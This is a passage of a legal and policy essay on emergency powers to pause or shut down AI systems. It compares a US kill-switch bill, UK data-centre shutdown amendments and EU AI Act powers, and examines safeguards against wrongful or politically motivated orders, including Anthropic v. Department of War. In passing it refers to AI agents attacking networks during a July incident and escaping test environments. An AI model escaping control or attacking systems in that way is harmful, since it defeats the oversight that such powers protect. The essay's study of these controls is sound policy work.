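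Thierer objects that the rule on shutdown capability will lead companies to meet the official standard and stop there, when they would otherwise have competed to be safer. This may happen with standards that describe a method, but a developer that could not shut down its model at all would not be competing much on safety. His stronger objection is that officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use the emergency power immediately against a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports him, because OpenAI's staff had begun stopping the test before anyone in government could have known whom to order.

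In the TechRadar opinion piece *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the data-analytics company ThoughtSpot argues that large organizations run thousands of connected models and services, and that shutting them all down to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. He would prefer companies to know exactly which credentials and network connections each agent can use, and to be able to revoke only that access. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but his suggestion resembles the order to withdraw tools and credentials that a judge might choose. The bill's emergency clause mentions neither such measures nor an isolation order. The measures it lists are for a product with users, but the most dangerous agents of the summer were working inside their developer's own systems.

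By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. As introduced, a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules. If Congress passed the original version without also creating an emergency power, state officials would have fewer sources of evidence for a lawsuit and the federal government would be no better able to act.

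### The British amendments

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update Britain's security rules for essential services and extend them to data centres. In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding "last-resort powers" over AI. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists 11 supporters, including two Conservatives. The campaign group ControlAI backed the proposal, but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June, as summarised in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and sent it to the House of Lords without Sobel's clause. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a revised version proposed by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron.

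Both versions would allow ministers to make regulations letting the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data centre or a widely used AI system, so passing the amendment would not have created the power by itself. Before using it, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a "reasonable likelihood" of severe, large-scale harm such as the disruption of essential services. That standard would probably be easier to satisfy than Winter, though the requirement that a network already be compromised makes up for much of the difference.

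As drafted, the power would not cover a training run that had not yet compromised any network, however dangerous the government thought it was. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, nevertheless told supporters that it would also help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI in Britain. Once a network had been compromised, the minister could close the whole data centre, stopping any training inside it. That is a blunt remedy for a building with many tenants, and neither version provides for cutting its network connections instead.

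Some of the safeguards are better than the American ones. The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Data centres would have to practise for a shutdown. Before they could resume, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The High Court could confirm, vary or cancel a requirement, or order compensation, which H.R. 9917 does not offer. But neither version expressly requires anyone to preserve the logs or the model's weights, so there might be little evidence to investigate before restarting.

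The High Court safeguard also has a drafting gap. In Sobel's version, the minister has to give written reasons and tell the operator about the court only after using separate enforcement powers, such as closing premises because of a suspected offence. Neither duty applies if the operator obeys the original direction. The operator could still ask for ordinary judicial review, but the clause requires only a report to Parliament, not reasons for the operator. The Lords version also added a subsection on criminal penalties of up to two years in prison without updating the cross-references that follow it, so the duty to give reasons now refers to the penalties instead of the enforcement powers. A court would probably interpret the clause as intended, but it would be better to correct the cross-references than to rely on that.

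The government opposed the Lords amendment, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (Mondaq, *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). According to TechRadar, it also argued that blocking a model at home would not stop people from building or misusing it abroad. This is a serious objection to a British shutdown of an American model, but a weaker one to an order isolating a cluster in Britain that is attacking a hospital's network, because that order would protect the hospital wherever the model was built. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) covers the related complaint that a switch will not help much while British companies depend on foreign technology.

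Ministers have not ruled out restrictions altogether. In early September they were exploring powers to limit access to AI systems that pose serious national-security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). Such powers sound closer to the American directive of June than to a data-centre shutdown. On 19 October ministers instead put forward a clause to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises the clause for giving officials very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

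Miller, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, makes the opposite complaint in *Cyber security*. He points out that the clause applies only when a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent has caused an incident, so a near miss would be reported voluntarily, if at all. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he replied that he might have to write to her. The bill had not become law by early December, when IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming".

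The British government has therefore rejected a power to stop AI systems and asked for a power to investigate them. Those priorities are defensible after the July attack, since a lack of information caused more delay than a lack of authority. But if an investigator found that an agent was about to escape, somebody would still need the power to stop it.

### What the European Commission can order

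In the European Union, some of these powers are already law. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, as Perez notes, but that is a design rule. The Commission directly supervises developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and its enforcement powers over them took effect on 2 August 2026. TechRadar's contributor is right that Article 55, which sets out the duties of developers of the most capable models, contains no red button. Article 93 comes closer, as it allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

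The European Commission can fine a developer that ignores its request up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require a developer to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated grounds for concern. It may also open a structured dialogue with the developer and make the developer's promises binding.

This procedure takes weeks or months. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, gives the Commission no express power to order interim measures against a general-purpose model. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission order interim measures against a very large platform in an emergency, for a limited period, on a preliminary finding that the platform has broken the rules. Such an order is very similar to a TRO, except that the Commission issues it instead of a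 court. Adding a comparable article to the AI Act would be a modest change.

National authorities can already take provisional measures against a dangerous AI system on their own market, generally after giving its operator time to correct the problem. Such measures are hard to apply to training, because the AI Act mostly excludes research and development on a model before its release, and the powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model apply only once it is on the market.

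The act's procedural protections are closer to those of a restraining order. The Commission has to state its grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court. A challenge does not suspend the decision, but the court's president can suspend it, even ex parte, before the Commission has replied.

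### Perez's forty instruments

Few of the forty instruments in Perez's survey require anyone to stop anything, and none fully describes how to coordinate a stop. But the language of stopping is widespread. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, for instance, provides for an "emergency shutdown". Perez thinks this vocabulary misleads legislators because it makes stopping sound like a matter of building a reliable switch. He thinks they should decide what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts.

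| | US directive of 12 June | AI Kill Switch Act | Lords amendment | EU powers over general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What can trigger it | Unpublished; officials cited a way around the safeguards | An incident that has already happened outside testing | A compromised network and a catastrophic risk | Breach of the act, or a serious risk found by an evaluation |
| Expiry date | None announced | None | None | None required |
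| Hearing | None known | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | High Court, with gaps | Before the measure, or promptly afterwards if urgent |
| Evidence to preserve | Unpublished | Weights and telemetry | Not specified | Not specified |
| Conditions for restarting | Negotiated | Not specified | Incident report and preventive steps | Not specified |
| Reaches a training run | No | Not expressly | Only by closing the data centre | Mostly not |
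| Position at the end of 2026 | Lifted | In committee | Rejected by the government | In force |

Most of the entries about who decides and on what evidence have at least a partial answer. The weakest answers are about whose knowledge is considered. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary would consult two other senior officials and rely on reports from the company. Neither Hugging Face, which detected the July attack, nor an outside evaluator would have a formal role. The bill also exempts the companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws, which is understandable for security flaws but would keep useful facts from anyone preparing an affidavit.

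The EU does somewhat better because a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate the model. An American bill could go further by letting an evaluator or a victim file a sworn alert and requiring the Secretary to answer it in writing within a day. If the Secretary declined to act, the evaluator or victim could show the refusal to a judge.

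## Wrongful and politically motivated orders

An official with the power to stop an AI system might fail to use it when she should, or use it without good cause. Perez compares this to an escalator's stop button, which riders can ignore in an emergency or press for no reason, causing a sudden halt that can injure people. A judge could pause R-17 because an honest expert misread a log, or because a rival developer or an angry cabinet secretary wanted to hurt the company. Compensation can repair some of the damage in either case, but deliberate abuse also calls for rules that make it harder.

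### What the bond pays for

Under Rule 65(c), a federal judge may grant a TRO or a preliminary injunction only if the applicant gives security, in an amount the judge considers proper, to pay the costs and damages of anyone "found to have been wrongfully enjoined or restrained". Courts generally take this to mean someone who had a right all along to do what the order forbade, so an applicant who acted in good faith can still owe money.

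That definition works badly for AI. Few laws forbid dangerous training, so a developer might have had a legal right to continue a run that was about to cause a disaster, and could collect from the applicant who prevented it. An AI statute should instead make an order wrongful if the incident in the affidavit never happened, or if the danger had already ended.

The amount of the bond usually limits what a wrongly restrained party can recover. In *W.R. Grace & Co. v. Local Union 759* (1983), the Supreme Court noted that someone harmed by an erroneous injunction has no claim for damages without a bond. There are exceptions, for instance when the applicant sued maliciously. Because of the limit, an honest applicant knows the most she can lose. Without it, few people with good but uncertain claims would dare to ask for an order.

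A bond that is too small leaves the restrained party with a loss it cannot recover. In *Mead Johnson & Co. v. Abbott Laboratories* (2000), the Seventh Circuit advised judges to err on the high side when setting bonds. A bond that is too large does less harm, because the restrained party still has to prove its loss to collect anything.

This advice is hard to follow for a large computing cluster. The 14-day pause in the earlier example costs $67.2 million in idle chips, and a $1 million bond would cover about 1.5% of that. But a $67.2 million bond would rule out almost every applicant except a wealthy competitor, the applicant a judge should trust least. Judges often set token bonds for public-interest groups. In an AI case, the judge could start with a short order and modest security, then require more security if the applicant wants an extension after testers have examined the model.

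The federal government never has to post security, because Rule 65(c) exempts the United States, its officers and its agencies. The exemption does not mention the states, so a judge could require a bond from a state attorney general, though the amount might be very low. A developer usually cannot sue the federal government for its losses afterwards either. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court cancel an unlawful agency order but not award money damages for it. In March 2025 the White House nevertheless told government lawyers to demand security from people who seek injunctions against federal policies.

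In England, by contrast, a private applicant for an interim injunction normally promises to pay whatever damages the court later orders, without a fixed limit. But in *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a public authority enforcing the law does not generally have to make that promise. So in both countries, public authorities usually take the least financial risk when they seek an order against a developer, even though they have the most power to restrain one.

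### Damages for a wrongful seizure

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a more drastic order than a TRO. Without hearing the other side, a judge can send federal officers to seize property, such as a laptop full of stolen designs, to stop a trade secret from spreading. The applicant must show that the other party would evade an ordinary restraining order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The applicant must also not have publicized the request, and cannot look at the seized property while the court holds it.

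The judge must hold a hearing within seven days unless the people affected agree to another date, and the burden of proof stays on the applicant. Anyone harmed by a wrongful or excessive seizure can sue the applicant for lost profits and damaged goodwill, and normally for legal fees too. If the applicant acted in bad faith, the court can add punitive damages. Injured third parties can recover more than the amount the applicant posted as security.

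The word "excessive" would be useful in an AI statute. Microsoft had a reasonable case against the malware on No-IP's network, but its order also cut off many innocent customers. A cloud provider's other tenants should have a claim if an applicant asks a court to isolate a whole building when isolating one cluster would have been enough.

Lost profits would be harder to adapt, since a model in training has not earned anything yet. A developer would say that the pause made it lose its lead over rivals, and no judge could put a reliable price on that. Idle chips are easier to value, because the order could state their rental cost at the outset, $200,000 an hour in the example, and the developer would multiply it by the length of the pause. A wrongful seven-day pause would then entitle the developer to $33.6 million plus legal fees.

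Liability for a wrongful order should depend on who applied for it and whether they were honest. An evaluator or a hacked company that made an honest mistake should lose no more than its bond, or it may stay silent the next time. An applicant who knowingly swore to something false, or hid the fact that the run had already stopped, should pay the full loss. A competitor should pay the full loss even if it was honest, because it can profit from a wrongful pause. If delaying a rival's product by a week is worth $100 million to a competitor, it would still gain $80 million after losing a $20 million bond.

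When a federal agency is to blame, Congress would have to consent to the claim. Officials who might cost the government $33.6 million may hesitate in a real emergency, but Congress could reduce that risk by paying from general funds instead of the agency's budget. A payment of $33.6 million is small compared with the harm that would justify an emergency order, and the prospect of paying it would make somebody in government examine the mistake.

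### Choosing a judge

Compensation cannot undo a delay, and delay may be all that a company's opponent wanted, so the procedure also has to make abuse difficult at the start. The easiest abuse is to file where a sympathetic judge will probably get the case. Federal courts usually assign cases at random, but some divisions have only one or two judges. In 2021, patent owners filed more than a fifth of the country's new patent cases in Waco, Texas, where a single judge heard them. The following year the district's chief judge began distributing Waco's patent cases among a dozen judges.

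AI companies can choose their courts too. In August 2025 Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, Texas, where none of the four has its headquarters. Judge Mark Pittman kept the case but drily encouraged the companies to consider moving their headquarters there.

In 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, recommended assigning judges at random from across the whole district when a lawsuit seeks to block or compel state or federal action. The policy is not binding, and the Northern District of Texas declined to adopt it. The policy also would not cover a rival's application for an order against a private developer.

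Random assignment within a district does not stop a group of applicants from trying several districts. If three of a district's 20 judges would sign almost any pause order, one applicant has a 15% chance of drawing one of them. If ten allied applicants file in ten such districts, the chance that at least one draws such a judge is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Applicants should therefore have to disclose under oath any other application they know of about the same training run or cluster, and later applications should go to the judge who heard the first. Even then, the first applicant could choose the district.

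### Repeating the order: the drilling moratorium

An applicant who loses, or whose order is about to expire, can also seek the same order under another name. The best-known example involves an agency, the Department of the Interior. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. On 28 May Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the rigs, sued along with other companies.

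Judge Martin Feldman, in New Orleans, granted a preliminary injunction on 22 June. He thought the department had not explained why the failure of one rig justified stopping them all. The department's safety report also gave the impression that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, but several said publicly that they had not.

Salazar announced the same day that he would issue another moratorium. On 8 July an appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's injunction, and four days later Salazar withdrew the first order and issued a second. He gave fuller reasons for the new order, but it covered much the same rigs. It was to last until 30 November, but he lifted it on 12 October.

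Feldman held the department in civil contempt in February 2011 and ordered it to pay the companies' legal fees. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2013), the Fifth Circuit reversed him, two to one. Feldman's injunction had forbidden the department to enforce the May moratorium but not to issue a new one. The second moratorium frustrated the injunction's purpose, but the majority thought the department had not violated its terms.

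A judge who lifts a pause order should therefore write that the applicant may not get another against the same run without new facts. The order should define "new facts", because a model in training changes every hour and an official could claim that each checkpoint is a new danger. The judge could require a new incident or test result, so that further training alone would not count. If Salazar had learned something important about the safety of other rigs, the second moratorium might have met even this standard, and rightly so. The department could have presented the new evidence to Feldman first.

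The bar should also cover other federal agencies. The Department of War and the Commerce Department each acted against Anthropic in 2026, less than four months apart. No public evidence connects the two actions, but an administration determined to stop a company could act through a second department if a judge restrained only the first.

### Anthropic v. Department of War

The Department of War's action against Anthropic is the best recent test of how courts handle an emergency measure with a suspected political motive, though it concerned government purchasing and did not stop any training. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024 under terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead, and the company refused to drop the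 two limits.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, saying he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

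The reasons came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, signed a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued on 9 March and asked for a TRO. The docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that Judge Lin held a 21-minute video conference the next day, gave the government a week to answer, and set a hearing for 24 March. The TRO request thus led straight to a hearing on a preliminary injunction, and she granted the injunction on 26 March. She wrote that the measures appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). The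 First Amendment protects criticism of the government. Fortune (2026) quotes her view that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", which her order left it free to do.

The court was fast and sympathetic, but it did not prevent all the harm. Because Lin delayed the injunction for a week, it took effect 34 days after Trump's post. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's measures, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A 34-day pause of the cluster in the earlier example would cost $163.2 million.

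The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the Ninth Circuit put the appeal on hold until a related case in Washington ended. In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the injunction permanent. She refused the government's request for another seven-day delay because the government had obeyed the first injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it.

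### How Lin tested the motive

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

Lin found that the government had failed to do this. The two limits on Claude's use had been in place for about two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and praised its work. Nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and the memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that the company was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

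The technical case against Anthropic was also mistaken. Michael's memorandum warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests each new model before deploying it. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn statement on 17 March but dropped it from his next one, on 24 March. The government then argued that Anthropic might corrupt future versions. Lin answered that the department controls when it deploys them, so the danger was not urgent and the company should have had a chance to respond first.

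*Carroll* predicts this mistake when officials hear only their own side. One conversation with Anthropic's engineers might have corrected it. An official who believed that a paused model could still reach the internet could make a similar mistake.

Hegseth had also withheld the documents behind his decision from Anthropic until it sued. Lin saw no evidence that they were too sensitive to share, and the government later filed the whole record on the court's public docket. She relied on an August ruling in another case, where the D.C. Circuit held that the government must normally give a company the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before labelling it a national security risk. The government can skip that step if it shows a particular need to act urgently, such as a risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money.

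### The second court

The same officials had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Challenges to that exclusion go directly to the D.C. Circuit, which ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The statute in Lin's case is about an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while the second covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive.

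The disagreement goes beyond the wording. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. The majority held that prompt notice after the decision and a chance to contest it were enough, and found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

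Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling lets the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic in a brief, where they called "conclusion first and justification later" the hallmark of pretext, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government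 rulings in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. In October the government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit was pending.

### Which safeguards answer which abuse

| Abuse | Safeguard | What it would do | Where it falls short |
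| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a friendly judge | Random assignment across the district, with later applications sent to the first judge | Makes the result harder to predict | The applicant still picks the district |
| Keeping evidence sealed | Disclosure when the order takes effect, and publication later | Lets the developer answer, then lets outsiders check | Classified evidence may stay secret |
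| Repeating an order | No reissue without a new incident or test result | Stops a string of temporary orders from becoming permanent | Another applicant or agency may try |
| Singling out a rival or critic | Written reasons, and a public record of comparable cases | Gives a judge something to test the motive against | A careful official can write neutral reasons |

Written reasons were the most useful safeguard in Lin's court because they let her compare the memorandum with the emails, and the first sworn statement with the second. But the department produced its reasons in one business day, after Hegseth had announced the result, so a rule that merely required reasons would not have prevented the abuse. An official who issues an emergency order should have to sign the reasons before it takes effect and list the milder measures he or she rejected. Michael's memorandum discussed no milder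 measures, although the statute required the Secretary to find that none was reasonably available.

A court should also hold the official to those reasons. The Supreme Court established in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) that judges review an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. In an AI emergency, the first reasons will be short and partly wrong, and the agency's engineers may later discover a different danger. The agency should then ask the judge for a new order based on that danger, so that officials can't quietly replace a failed reason with a new one.

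Random assignment can prevent an applicant from choosing the judge, but judges can still disagree. Lin and the majority in Washington reached opposite conclusions about why the same officials had acted. If a pause order had depended on that question, the outcome would have depended partly on which judge was assigned. Under a statute with a specific trigger, such as a model's escape from its test environment, the decision would depend less on the judge's view of anyone's motives.

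A court could unseal the application and the order 30 days after the order ends, and remove technical details that would help an attacker. Officials who expect their affidavits to become public will probably write them more carefully. Publication would come too late to help the company under the order, but it would show other developers what to avoid.

Selective use is the hardest abuse to prove because the developer must show that the agency treated similar cases differently. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that defendants who claimed that prosecutors had singled them out by race had to show that the government had not prosecuted people of other races in a similar position. A paused developer would need to know whether its rivals had similar incidents, but their reports to the government may be confidential. The agency could instead give the judge a list of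 comparable incidents and what it did about each. If six developers had each reported an escaped AI agent and the agency had paused only the one that criticised the president, it should have to explain why.

### When the executive controls the evidence and the enforcement

These safeguards depend on the government obeying judges. The US marshals, who enforce federal court orders, and the prosecutors who normally handle criminal contempt are all part of the Justice Department. The government obeyed Lin's injunction, but it did not obey the order protecting the passengers on the flights to El Salvador.

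An order that expires automatically gives a developer more protection than one it has to persuade a judge to lift. If the agency's order lapses on the fifth day because no judge has confirmed it, the developer can restart R-17 without any action by the government. Officials who want the pause to continue then have to defy the law openly, for example by sending agents to the data centre.

The government would not have all the evidence either. The developer has the model and its logs, so a court-appointed expert could test on isolated machines whether R-17 does what an official claims. An expert could not use such tests to check secret intelligence about people, such as a warning that a foreign spy is about to steal the weights. The judge would have to trust the government's account or refuse the order. If she granted it, she could at least order isolation instead of a pause, since isolation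 protects against theft with less disruption.

Courts can do little when a government chooses not to enforce the law against a company it favours. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. That is another reason to let victims and state attorneys general apply to a judge for an emergency order, though some attorneys general will have political reasons of their own to pursue an AI company.

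A government can also get a developer to comply without issuing an order. It buys AI services, grants security clearances and controls exports, so a developer may decide that a lawsuit would do it more harm than a delay. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI went to court over the government's demands in June.
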